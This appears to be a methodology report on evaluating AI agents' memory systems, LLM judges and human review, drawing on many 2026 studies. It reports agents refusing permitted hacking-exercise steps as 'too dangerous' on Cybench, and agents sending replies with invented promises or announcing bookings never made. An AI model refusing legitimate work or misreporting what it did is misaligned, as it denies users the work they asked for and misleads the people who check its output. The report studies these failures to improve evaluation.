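The researchers added the last rule after agents paid refunds as soon as they were given the amount. The test run then started with a correct database and passed even though the agent had remembered nothing. In the pilot study's 9,940 runs, 22 test runs began with the goal already met, and the benchmark counted them as failures.

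Without memory, agents in the pilot completed none of the tasks that needed an earlier fact, but 83 to 100 per cent of those that did not. This means the leak check had worked and the agents could operate the tools. Adding any type of memory raised success on the simplest tasks, which need one unchanged fact, by 55 to 100 percentage points.

The types of memory performed differently on tasks involving facts that had changed. The table gives success rates on these tasks for support, IT and personal assistance, in that order.

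| Type of memory | gpt-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier transcripts in the prompt | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Search for passages with similar meaning | 70 / 38 / 37% | 70 / 45 / 60% | 90 / 95 / 30% |
| Summary rewritten after each run | 98 / 80 / 100% | 100 / 90 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 93 / 90 / 90% | 100 / 100 / 90% | 100 / 100 / 70% |

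A search for "agreed refund" returns both $18 and $25, with nothing to show which is newer. The full transcripts preserve the order of events, while the summary and the fact store usually drop the old value. Search scores also varied widely. In the support tasks, gpt-4.1-mini scored 45, 90 and 75 per cent on three generated sets of the same kind of task, so a single set could have made the same system look poor or excellent. Combining search with the fact store didn't help. In the pilot, the combination scored 50 to 80 per cent on changed facts, compared with 75 to 100 per cent for the fact store alone, because the search returned the old values.

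MERIT also inserts outdated values, contradictions and irrelevant facts into memory, and measures the harm as the drop in success rate compared with clean memory. It tested this only on support tasks. When 30 per cent of records were outdated, the combined system's success rate fell by 25 percentage points. The fact store's fell by 20, but that drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Contradictions and irrelevant facts had small effects that could have been due to chance.

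To compare costs, the benchmark meters every model call, including those the memory system makes. The price of one additional success is:

cost per extra success = (cost per run with memory − cost per run without) / (success rate with memory − success rate without)

On simple support tasks, a run cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the fact store and $0.00126 with full transcripts. Each extra success with the fact store cost about $0.0002. The fact store was the best value for both support and personal assistance, but search was cheaper per success in IT, where the fact store missed many configuration details. In all three settings, the best-value memory produced 2.7 to 3.9 times as many extra successes per dollar as full transcripts. These amounts are too small to matter for most businesses, but no series had more than six runs, and full transcripts would cost much more for a customer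 with years of history.

### Correct facts that the agent did not use

In the tasks with changed facts in MERIT's pilot, search returned the correct, latest value in 55 test runs. The agent acted on it in 30 of them, so the ignore rate was 1 − 30/55, or 0.45. The transcripts suggest that agents often saw the old and new values together but failed to work out which was current, and so chose the old one, averaged them or asked the user.

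A program checked whether the agent had used a value by searching for it in the arguments of the agent's tool calls. A person labelled 100 runs and agreed with the program on 93. In the other seven, the person thought the agent had used the value, usually in a different format, so the program's ignore rates tend to be too high. The error is probably small for the 55 runs. The final-state check, which does not depend on the program, passed an average of 50 per cent of these tasks across the three settings. This is consistent with 30 successes in about 60 tasks.

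A low score may also reflect caution. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75 per cent of the support tasks with changed facts when it had the full transcripts, while the three weaker models completed all of them. Opus quoted the right refund but declined to pay it because the only evidence for the new amount was the customer's word. It asked for a supervisor's approval instead, as many shops would want. An evaluator should compare each model's score with its score on full transcripts, so that caution does not count as forgetting.

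MERIT's evidence is limited because most of its 23,440 runs used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, outdated model, and the simulated users followed scripts. Each combination of setting, difficulty and memory type had only ten series of runs. Search also did worse than the other memory types with a newer model in a small check on support tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75 per cent with search and 100 per cent with the summary, the fact store or full transcripts.

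Each type of memory also had only one main implementation, and the choice of implementation greatly affected the results. When a language model wrote the summaries instead of a program that truncated text, success on changed facts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, 15 to 70 per cent and 0 to 100 per cent. In IT tasks that needed several facts, the fact store's success fell from 100 to 40 per cent when a language model replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts. The results are therefore weak evidence about any particular commercial product.

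### Whether good retrieval ensures good use

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, give a formal reason to expect a gap between what a memory holds and what an agent gains from it. They measure loss, the expected cost of wrong decisions:

retained value = lowest possible loss with empty memory − lowest possible loss with this memory

realized value = this agent's loss with empty memory − this agent's loss with this memory

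In the paper's example, an agent must say whether project A is complete, whether project B has a valid audit receipt, and whether a joint release, which requires both, can go ahead. Wrong answers add 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to the loss, respectively. Each project is equally likely to be ready or not, so the lowest expected loss without memory is 3/8. If memory records only the state of project A, an ideal agent can reduce the expected loss to 1/4, so the retained value is 1/8. But an agent that falls back on a default plan whenever any information is missing still has an expected loss of 3/8. The realized value is then zero, even though the memory is correct and useful.

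AMA-Bench shows how much accuracy real memory systems lose at each stage. In a simulated grid world, Zhao and colleagues gave a model exactly the transcript steps it needed, with no memory system involved, and it answered 46 per cent of questions correctly. When four memory systems processed those steps first, accuracy fell to between 27 and 37 per cent. When the systems also had to find the right records, it fell to between 20 and 26 per cent. The best stage to improve varied by system. Almost all of MemoryBank's loss came from processing the steps, while HippoRAG2 lost more in retrieval.

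WorldMemArena supports the same conclusion. Of the ten systems compared, MemGPT retrieved the most evidence, 85 per cent, and gave the most correct answers, but it answered only 58 per cent of the questions correctly.

*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory products on 40 of MemoryArena's shopping tasks with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Such product tests are often relevant to buyers, but they provide less evidence on this question.

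| Memory product | Records retrieved per task | Records marked as used | Steps completed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.8% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 11.4 | 84% | 31.6% | 1.4% |
| Hindsight | 14.5 | 71% | 31.1% | 0.8% |
| Acontext | 14.7 | 15% | 26.1% | 0% |

Acontext retrieved the most records, but its agents used the fewest. Waseem and colleagues did not measure whether the agents needed those records. The agents may have been right to ignore them, since Acontext stores descriptions of skills rather than facts about purchases, and two of its records came with the product. The usage figures also come partly from word overlap between the records and the answer, which would miss advice that an agent followed without repeating it. The study is good evidence that the number of retrieved records is a poor measure of memory, but it only weakly supports the claim that agents ignore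 useful records.

The gain also depended on the model. Mem0 raised the share of steps completed by 16.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Opus 4.8, but made no difference for Gemini. An evaluator therefore has to test a memory system with the model that will use it.

The main evidence that recall does predict task success also comes from AMA-Bench. Zhao and colleagues connected six memory systems to the same agent and compared how well it answered questions about the past with how often it completed tasks. The correlation was 0.96 in a text-based game and 0.98 on database queries. If this held generally, an evaluator could skip the expensive task runs and just ask questions.

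These correlations do not contradict MERIT, because they compare the averages of six systems, while MERIT's ignore rate concerns individual runs with one system. A better memory can help an agent answer and act even if the agent still doesn't use many of the facts it receives. The questions also measure more than retrieval, since the agent must use what it retrieved to answer them. They were about the same kind of work as the tasks, unlike LoCoMo's questions about conversations. Questions about an agent's own work can therefore eliminate weak memory systems with little effort, but the remaining candidates need testing on tasks.

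### What happens as irrelevant records accumulate

An agent's memory may work in its first week but fail after a year of use. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu et al., 2026) tested this by keeping the evidence for each LongMemEval question fixed and adding up to 400 unrelated conversations. The average history grew from about 4,200 tokens to just over a million. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory no more than twice.

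| Memory system | Agent's model | Success with no unrelated conversations | Success with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 58.2% |
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-32B | 82.6% | 63.5% |
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 68.8% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-32B | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 80.1% |

HippoRAG was better for every model when the memory held few records, but LiCoMemory was better for the two larger models when it held 400 unrelated conversations. Testing only with a small memory would therefore have led to the wrong choice for those two models. HippoRAG searches once, and its agents gave more wrong answers as unrelated records took up more of the limited space in the results. LiCoMemory lets the agent search repeatedly. The smallest model often searched too many times, even with no unrelated conversations, while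 the largest rarely did.

Mem0 did much worse under these rules. With Qwen3-32B, its success rate fell from 37.6 to 7.0 per cent, mainly because the share of runs with more than two searches rose from 46 to 84 per cent. Some of those runs may have ended in a correct answer, so a team that allows more searches could see a higher score. The limit should match the number of searches the real system can make.

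The losses were smaller on LoCoMo, so the size of the effect depends on the material. Shao and colleagues added only irrelevant conversations and did not test outdated or contradictory records, which also build up in real use. In MERIT, outdated records clearly harmed the system that combined search with a fact store.

### A procedure for testing an agent's memory

1. List the facts from earlier runs that the agent will need, including some that change. For each, write a task in which the fact determines a tool call. Add tasks for which no fact exists, where the agent should ask instead of guessing.
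2. State each fact in an earlier run. Check that the agent cannot find it anywhere else, and that the goal is not already met when the test run begins.
3. Run every task with no memory and again with the correct facts in the prompt. If the agent passes without memory, the fact has leaked. If it usually fails with the facts in front of it, the task is too hard to compare memory systems.
4. Run the tasks with each memory system and the model that will use it. Record what the system stored, what it returned and what the agent did, then calculate the measure for each stage.
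5. Report changed facts separately. Then add outdated records and measure how far success falls.
6. Add unrelated records until the memory is as large as it will become in use, and set a realistic limit on searches.
7. Read the runs in which the agent had the right fact and did not act on it. Some will be errors, but in others the agent may have had good reason to ask for confirmation.
8. Report the memory gain and the cost per extra success, counting the memory system's own model calls.

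## Setting up and testing a language model as judge

An LLM judge's accuracy depends on which model the evaluator picks, what they put in the prompt, what question they ask and what they do with the answer. A bad choice can produce a judge that gives confident verdicts but detects almost no errors.

### What the judge sees

The simplest judge reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply, so it misses many faults. For example, a shop's agent that refunds the right amount without checking eligibility can send exactly the same reply as an agent that checks first. No model can tell those two runs apart from the reply alone.

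The full transcript shows the missing check. A list of what changed in the environment, such as the database records before and after the run, exposes other faults, including a booking that the agent announced but never made, or an unwanted write that is easy to overlook in a long transcript. The judge also needs the policy, although Im's judge still passed some forbidden writes when given it.

A judge may need facts that appear in neither the transcript nor the policy. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Its judge receives the agent's actions, screenshots and final answer, along with a profile of the user's true preferences and details that only the simulated user knows, such as the size of the party. Without the party size, the judge would have to guess whether a table for two was right. It also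 gets the phone's clock time so that it can work out which day "tomorrow" was. Errors in this reference material can carry over into the judge's grades, so the material needs the same checking as any other ground truth.

Giving a judge more material does not always make it more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judge designs, each with five models, on 931 runs by phone agents that people had labelled as successes or failures. Their own simple design gives the model the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. With GPT-5-mini, it was right 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent when given only the last screenshot. But when they fixed the total number of pixels, accuracy was 86.7 per cent with 192 tiny screenshots and 90.3 per cent with 12 larger ones. Adding a text list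 of the buttons and fields on the screen made little difference.

A judge can be too lenient when it grades a run in pieces. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that looked at each screenshot of a phone run separately and counted a criterion as met if any one screenshot seemed to meet it. This judge wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for a judge that read the whole run. Its kappa with human reviewers was between 0.51 and 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the whole-run judge. The rule encourages leniency because each extra screenshot is another chance to accept a criterion wrongly. If a judge wrongly accepts a criterion on 1 per cent of screenshots, independently, it will do so at least once in about a third of runs with 40 screenshots.

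### The question and the permitted answers

Ning and colleagues write roughly five yes-or-no criteria for each task, because a question like "Did the agent handle this well?" leaves the judge to decide what matters. Some criteria concern actions, such as whether the agent made a reservation, and others concern choices, such as whether it picked the right restaurant. In the prompt, they instruct the judge to follow the literal wording of each criterion even if the user's request seems to demand more or less.

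When good practice varies, evaluators have to set a standard before the judge can apply it. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes MBABench-2.0, which asks agents to build financial models from scratch. Firms disagree on conventions such as whether negative numbers go in parentheses, so the researchers gave every agent a set of house standards. The judge checks the workbook against those standards instead of deciding which conventions are acceptable.

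Anthropic recommends a separate judge call for each dimension of quality. Ning and colleagues instead put all of a task's criteria into one call and asked for a verdict and an explanation on each. Their judge agreed with people on 95.7 per cent of criteria. One call can therefore work for a few criteria, though Ning and colleagues did not compare it with separate calls. Separate calls cost more because each one sends the transcript again. A team can grade a small sample both ways and see whether the verdicts differ.

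Evaluators commonly ask the judge for its reasoning before its verdict, as Mohammadi does in trajectory-judge, so that the model works through the evidence first. Mohammadi's judge also gives the number of the first faulty step and the type of fault. When it detected a wrong step, rather than a missing one, it gave the correct step number in all 209 cases. These runs had only about six steps, so this is much easier than finding a mistake in a run of 150. The judge gave the wrong type of fault in 29 per cent of its detections, so its labels would be unreliable for counting causes.

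An evaluator can also ask the judge which of two runs is better. This comparison can reveal small differences between two versions of an agent when both pass or both fail. But it cannot show whether either run is acceptable, so deciding whether to release an agent requires pass-or-fail verdicts.

A judge that may answer only "pass" or "fail" has to choose even when evidence is missing, so the prompt should state which verdict to favor in that case. Ning and colleagues tell their judge to accept a criterion only on clear evidence, so missing evidence counts against the agent. Mohammadi does the opposite, telling a judge that sees only the agent's reply not to treat the unseen steps as evidence of a fault.

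Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" as a third option. The evaluator can then count the undecided runs and send them to a person. If a judge passes 80 runs out of 100, fails 12 and cannot decide on 8, the success rate is between 80 and 88 per cent, before allowing for the judge's errors. A judge can also answer "Unknown" in every difficult case, so the share of unknowns should be reported with its accuracy on the rest. Neither Ning and colleagues nor Mohammadi offered their judges an "Unknown" option, so their results don't show whether it improves accuracy.

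### Judges that can inspect files

A plain judge gets everything in its prompt. An agentic judge can use tools to look for evidence, such as by opening a spreadsheet and following a formula from one sheet to another. Some products need this. For example, one MBABench-2.0 criterion requires a single labelled date to control the spreadsheet's whole timeline, so that an analyst can postpone a deal by changing one cell. A judge couldn't check this from a picture of the sheet. Poeltl and colleagues use programs to grade 20 of their 129 criteria, including whether the final figures are right, and an agentic judge running on GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the other 109.

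More elaborate judge designs did not improve accuracy on recorded phone runs. Wang and colleagues compared their simple design with five adapted from existing benchmarks, including one from AgentRewardBench, a test of judges for web agents. In 25 comparisons, the simple design was significantly more accurate 15 times and never significantly less accurate. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens per run. The design closest to it in accuracy used 21,900 and scored 90.6 per cent, 0.2 points lower. When the researchers excluded the two weakest designs, the choice of model explained 49 per cent of the variation in accuracy and the choice of design explained 11 per cent.

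None of those judges could open the phone's apps, however, so the results are a reason to avoid complicated prompts but not evidence against letting a judge inspect the agent's work. Mohammadi cites earlier research in which a judge that inspected intermediate work did better than a plain one. A judge with tools should work on a copy of the environment so that it can't alter what it is grading.

### Position, length and self-preference

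Research on chat answers has found three common biases in LLM judges. *Position bias* is a preference for the answer shown first, or for the one shown second. *Length bias* is a preference for the longer answer. *Self-preference* is a preference for answers from the judge's own model or related models.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measures the first two without human labels. The method damages a copy of a good answer by dropping sentences or changing numbers, then shows the judge the pair in both orders. To test for length bias, it pads the copy with repeated sentences, so the worse answer is also longer.

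KC tried this on one small model with ten reference answers in each of four languages. In English, the judge picked the better answer 7 percentage points more often when it came first. The verdict changed with the order in 37 per cent of pairs, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so evaluators should also report the share of changed verdicts. The judge preferred the padded answer in 7.5 per cent of English cases and 25 per cent of Hindi ones.

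All of these were ordinary text answers. KC describes corresponding tests for agent transcripts, including one that adds redundant steps to a run, but gives no results, so the size of either bias on agent transcripts is uncertain. A team that compares runs should show the judge every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

The position of evidence can affect a judge's verdict even when it grades one run at a time instead of comparing two answers. Wang and colleagues examined 48 phone runs that at least four of the five adapted designs misjudged when using GPT-5-mini. The most common cause, in 12 runs, was that the judges relied too much on the last screenshot when the proof of success had appeared earlier.

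There is better evidence on self-preference in agent runs, and so far it is reassuring. Wang and colleagues tested whether judges were more likely to pass failed runs by agents from their own model family. A Qwen judge was 8.8 percentage points less likely to pass them, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference. Poeltl and colleagues had judges from two companies grade the same workbooks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat one based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 11.3 points under the OpenAI judge and 11.6 under the Anthropic judge. The 0.3-point difference between the judges is well within the margin of error. These tests cover only a few model families, but an evaluator can easily run a similar check by grading the same runs with judges from two companies and seeing whether the gap between the agents changes.

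Differences in strictness between judges are a bigger practical problem. Of the 48 errors that GPT-5-mini made under nearly every design, 30 were good runs it rejected. Of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 78 such errors, 71 were bad runs it accepted. In MBABench-2.0, the stronger and more expensive judge gave scores about 1.9 points lower. Even with the same model and prompt, the number of correct runs flagged fell from 33 to 23 out of 100 when Mohammadi used a newer version of the program that serves the model. A team that changes anything about its judge should therefore regrade some old runs before comparing new scores with old ones.

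### A quality gate that ignored its judge

The final score also has to reflect the judge's verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a case where it did not. They studied their own company's product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge scored each test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate quality gate decided whether the conversation passed.

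In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the gate caught two. In a larger, overlapping batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none. The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so even a perfect judge would not have changed what the gate caught.

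The judge also had no scoring category for half of the 30 problem patterns that reviewers confirmed. These patterns concerned keeping track of the order, guardrails, recovery from a misunderstanding, or safety. In one test, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the judge classified this under brand voice.

The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations. A keyword search classed 114 of the notes as problems with the cart or with confirming the order, and the judge had marked down 113 of those conversations for brand voice. The gate failed none of the 220.

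Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often noticed the defects but the system then discarded its findings. The judge's notes concern the right subjects, but the researchers did not measure how many were correct. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19 per cent) and the other in 9 (11 per cent), whereas the judge wrote notes on 57 per cent of conversations. Unless both people missed most of the defects, many of those notes were false alarms, and a gate that failed every conversation with a note would have blocked many good ones.

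The count of 0 out of 23 also depends on one analyst's review, and the test conversations contained more long and complicated orders than real traffic would. The study is good evidence of how a badly connected system fails, but weak evidence of how many faults LLM judges miss in general. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories, connecting them to the gate and showing the judge the cart before and after each turn, but they have not yet tested these changes.

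### Testing a judge with planted faults

Trajectory-judge measures what a judge detects by planting faults in correct runs. Mohammadi takes a correct run at the simulated refund desk, makes one change to a copy, and replays the tool calls so that the results stay consistent with the change. The judge grades the original and the copy, and the evaluator computes:

detection = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

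A judge may flag a faulty run for a reason unrelated to the fault. A judge that flags half of all runs at random will flag half the faulty ones, but its detection score will be zero.

The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the agent's reply unchanged: skipping the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount, looking up an invented product code, and looking up the order again instead of reading the policy. The other two, stopping early and adding a promise with no basis in the transcript, change the reply. Mohammadi tested two small models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, that run on a single workstation.

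| Judge | Flagged, outcome intact | Flagged, outcome wrong | Clean runs flagged | Detection, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, sees only the reply | 45.1% | 84.0% | 33% | 0.163 |
| 14B, checks each step | 76.6% | 98.4% | 0% | 0.829 |
| 14B, checks each step, majority of three votes | 76.0% | 96.0% | 1% | 0.813 |
| 8B, checks each step | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | −0.012 |

The judge that saw only the reply had a detection score of just 0.048 on the faults that left the outcome intact. It flagged 45 per cent of them, but it flagged the clean originals almost as often. The whole score came from the invented promises, because for the other faults the judge's prompt was identical to the one for the clean run. Its verdicts depended mostly on the kind of request. For example, it flagged 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated an expired,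 non-refundable or wrong-customer request.

The 8B judge has the same problem in an extreme form. It caught 99 per cent of faults because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

The judge's instructions matter as well as the evidence it sees. Mohammadi gave the 14B model the full transcript but asked it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, its detection score was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. With the first prompt, it still caught every refund with a missing check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy.

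Planted faults also show which errors a judge misses. One of the invented promises was that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which appears nowhere in the transcript. The step-checking judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught the promise of a voucher all 8 times, but the other three promises only once in 42 runs. Asking the judge separately whether the tool results support each claim in the reply might fix this, though Mohammadi did not test it. Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority tripled the cost and did not help. For 32 of the 42 promises that the majority missed, none of the three votes had flagged the run.

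As with failure attribution, good results on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Mohammadi also had a language model drive the agent in 60 runs, and a program found faults in 13. A rerun of the step-checking judge caught 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, the most similar planted fault. In the 7 it missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a solution, which never happened in the runs with planted faults. Poeltl and colleagues found a similar gap. Their judge missed 3.4 per cent of the violations they had planted in workbooks, but 11.1 per cent of those that experts found in agents' real work. Planted faults are an easy way to reject a bad judge and find the kinds of fault it misses, but estimating its error rates in use requires real runs that people have labelled.

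### What a flag is worth when faults are rare

Three-quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test were faulty. In normal use, faults may be rare, and most flags can then be false alarms even if the judge catches many faults. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really are faulty:

precision = (fault rate × recall) / (fault rate × recall + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 5 per cent of runs are faulty. The judge that saw only the reply had a recall of 0.613 over all the planted faults and flagged 0.33 of clean runs:

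(0.05 × 0.613) / (0.05 × 0.613 + 0.95 × 0.33) = 0.031 / 0.344 ≈ 0.09

In 1,000 runs, it would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty ones and 314 of the 950 good ones. A reviewer would have to read the 345 flagged transcripts to find those 31 faulty ones. The same number of transcripts picked at random would contain about 17 faulty ones.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms, so its precision at the observed rates is 1. But a judge with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent could plausibly flag none of 100 clean runs, and at 3.6 per cent its precision would be only 0.55. If the judge flagged none of 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.4 per cent and its precision would be at least 0.92. An evaluator who wants to use a judge to block releases or alert staff therefore needs to test it on far more than 100 clean runs.

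False alarms also build up over a long list of criteria. The MBABench-2.0 judge wrongly flags 1.82 per cent of the criteria that a workbook meets. Over 109 criteria, a perfect workbook would get about two false flags on average, and if the errors are independent, about one in seven would get none. Poeltl and colleagues therefore let a workbook pass with a few violations, but allow fewer of the most important kind. Under their rule, a perfect workbook passes about 95 per cent of the time. Some workbooks with real faults also pass, so the team treats its pass rates as upper limits.

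An evaluator who combines several judges can reduce either false passes or false failures by changing how many votes a run needs. Wang and colleagues combined all six of their judge designs, each using GPT-5-mini. When they accepted runs that at least three judges passed, 90.0 per cent of the accepted runs were real successes, and they accepted 93.3 per cent of all successes. Requiring five votes raised the first figure to 95.1 per cent but lowered the second to 67.4 per cent. The stricter rule suits a team that would rather recheck good runs than accept bad ones. Evaluators can also use known error rates to correct an overall success rate.

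### Why some judges match people closely

Four of these studies compared judges with human labels on real agent work. For two of them, the kappa values in the table are estimates from the published accuracy and error rates.

| Study | What the judge graded | Human labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Phone runs, with the user's true preferences | 100 runs | 97.0% on success, 95.7% on criteria | 0.94, 0.89 |
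| Poeltl and colleagues | Finished workbooks | 12 workbooks, 1,152 verdicts | 96.4% on criteria | about 0.88 |
| Jang and colleagues | Phone runs | 128 runs | 89% on success | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | Phone runs, 30 combinations of design and model | 931 runs | 76.4% to 90.9% on success | about 0.5 to 0.8 |

Ning and colleagues built their tasks on the simulated phone that Jang and colleagues had created, which makes the two studies' results easier to compare. Jang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge, while Ning and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. They also gave it the user's true preferences and told it to apply each criterion literally. Any of these choices could have raised agreement, but the two studies can't show which mattered most.

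The two judges with the highest agreement had specific criteria that people had set in advance, and the evidence needed to apply them. Breaking a task into parts does not help by itself. In one of the weakest designs in the study by Wang and colleagues, the model lists its own subgoals and then looks for each one in a few screenshots at a time. This design was right 78 to 84 per cent of the time.

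Judges did worst when they were not shown the evidence, or when they had to notice that something was missing or impossible. The judge that saw only the reply is the clearest example. OSWorld-Pro's judge was also much worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible than whether the agent had completed it. In 54 of the 78 phone runs that Qwen misjudged under nearly every design, the agent had failed to meet a condition, such as choosing the *nearest* car park, or had finished only part of the task. Making each condition a separate criterion would at least direct the judge to look for it.

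High agreement figures can also make a judge look better than it is. In the MBABench-2.0 sample, the experts marked only about a fifth of the criteria as violated, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. The judge's 96.4 per cent accuracy is therefore less informative than the share of violations it missed, which was 11.1 per cent. The sample also contains only 12 workbooks. When the judge graded 90 workbooks three times each, it gave the same verdict all three times on 90 per cent of criteria. A workbook's score typically varied by about 3 points out of 100, so a difference of a point or two between two workbooks means little.

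For iPrefBench, two annotators each labelled a separate set of 50 runs, so their agreement with each other could not be measured. In the study by Wang and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4 per cent of runs before discussing their differences. The best judge matched the final labels 90.9 per cent of the time, so some of its errors may be on runs that people also find hard.

Published results are a reasonable guide for choosing which judge to try first. Wang and colleagues tested this on six phone benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked whichever of their 30 combinations did best on the other five. On average, the chosen combination was 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the best one for that benchmark. Refund or software tasks differ more from these phone benchmarks than the benchmarks differ from each other, so a team should expect a larger drop until it has measured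 the judge on its own transcripts.

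## Organising human review

A team can measure an LLM judge's accuracy on the team's own transcripts only if people have already labelled some of those runs as good or bad. These labelled runs form a *calibration set*.

Evaluators also need people to define success. Anthropic warns that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how an agent should handle unusual cases. It suggests letting product managers, salespeople and others close to customers write test tasks. People also judge qualities that no test captures, such as whether a software project's developers would want to maintain a piece of code.

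Readers of transcripts also notice faults that nobody thought to list. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe getting unexpectedly low scores when they tested agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had given up halfway. The scores therefore reflected what the agents were willing to do as well as what they could do.

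### Choosing the reviewers and the runs

The best reviewers are usually people who make the same kind of decision at work. In an early study, METR's own staff reviewed code written by agents, but for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid developers who maintain the projects. Some runs need two kinds of expertise. A refund manager can judge whether an agent followed the shop's policy, but may not be able to judge whether a script the agent wrote is safe, so someone else should review the script.

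Which runs to review depends on the purpose. To look for unknown faults, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that barely passed or failed, hit a step limit, produced tool errors, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Faults are likely to be more common in these runs than in the rest, so reviewers can't use them to estimate how common faults are overall.

To estimate a rate, an evaluator can divide the runs into groups (*strata*), pick runs at random within each, and weight the results by the size of the group. Suppose a judge passed 900 runs and failed 100. Reviewers label 50 from each group and find 2 bad runs among the passes and 40 among the failures:

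share of bad runs = (900 × 2/50 + 100 × 40/50) / 1,000 = (36 + 80) / 1,000 = 11.6 per cent

Without the weights, the answer would be 42 per cent. The judge caught an estimated 80 of the 116 bad runs, so its recall is about 69 per cent. That figure is uncertain, because each bad run found among the passes counts as 18 in the estimate. With 2 bad runs found in a sample of 50 passes, the judge could plausibly have missed from 4 to more than 120 bad runs. A team that cares about recall should therefore spend most of its labelling time on runs that the judge passed.

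### Keeping the labels independent

Reviewers should not know which model produced a run or how other graders scored it. Someone who has just read an LLM judge's explanation may look for reasons to agree with it, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is. Hiding this information rarely works perfectly. METR did not tell its reviewers whether a person or an AI had written each piece of code, but it says they may have guessed from the style.

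Each question needs its own label, because a single overall grade can hide that reviewers agree more on some questions than on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts several questions about reports that agents had written. The experts agreed well on whether the evidence allowed the agent to continue its analysis (kappa 0.76, using a version for three or more reviewers), but less on whether the report recommended something that the evidence ruled out (0.56).

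At least two people should label each run independently, then settle any disagreements by discussion, a majority vote or a third person's decision. The team should keep the original labels as well as the final ones, because the final labels don't show how hard each run was to label.

If the reviewers disagree often, the written criteria probably need work. The team should test the new wording on new runs, because a grader will look too accurate on the runs its designers used to fix it. Peng and colleagues used a first expert review of 30 decisions to correct their automatic scorer's rules, then froze the rules and measured the results on 60 new decisions.

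### A worked example

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests that involve pictures, such as adding an event to a calendar from a photo of a poster. To check their LLM judge, they picked 100 runs at random, 20 from each of five agents. Three experts in tool-calling agents labelled every run without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had exactly the same material as the judge, including its instructions, the criteria for success and a list of changes to the database.

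Pairs of experts agreed on 89 per cent of runs on average, with a kappa of 0.78. The majority vote became the reference label, and 44 runs passed. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority on 86 runs, with a kappa of 0.71, so it agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

The judge wrongly passed 2 of the 56 bad runs and wrongly failed 12 of the 44 good ones. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark's published success rates as lower bounds. Another judge, based on a Qwen model, agreed with the experts on 87 runs, but it passed 10 bad runs and failed only 3 good ones. A team choosing between the two would need these counts because the two agreed with the experts almost equally often. Even 100 labelled runs leave a lot of uncertainty. With 2 errors in 56 bad runs, the first judge's true rate of false passes could be as high as 12 per cent.

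Giving the experts only the evidence the judge had makes the comparison fair, but both will miss anything that evidence leaves out. Someone should therefore recheck a few runs with access to all the evidence.

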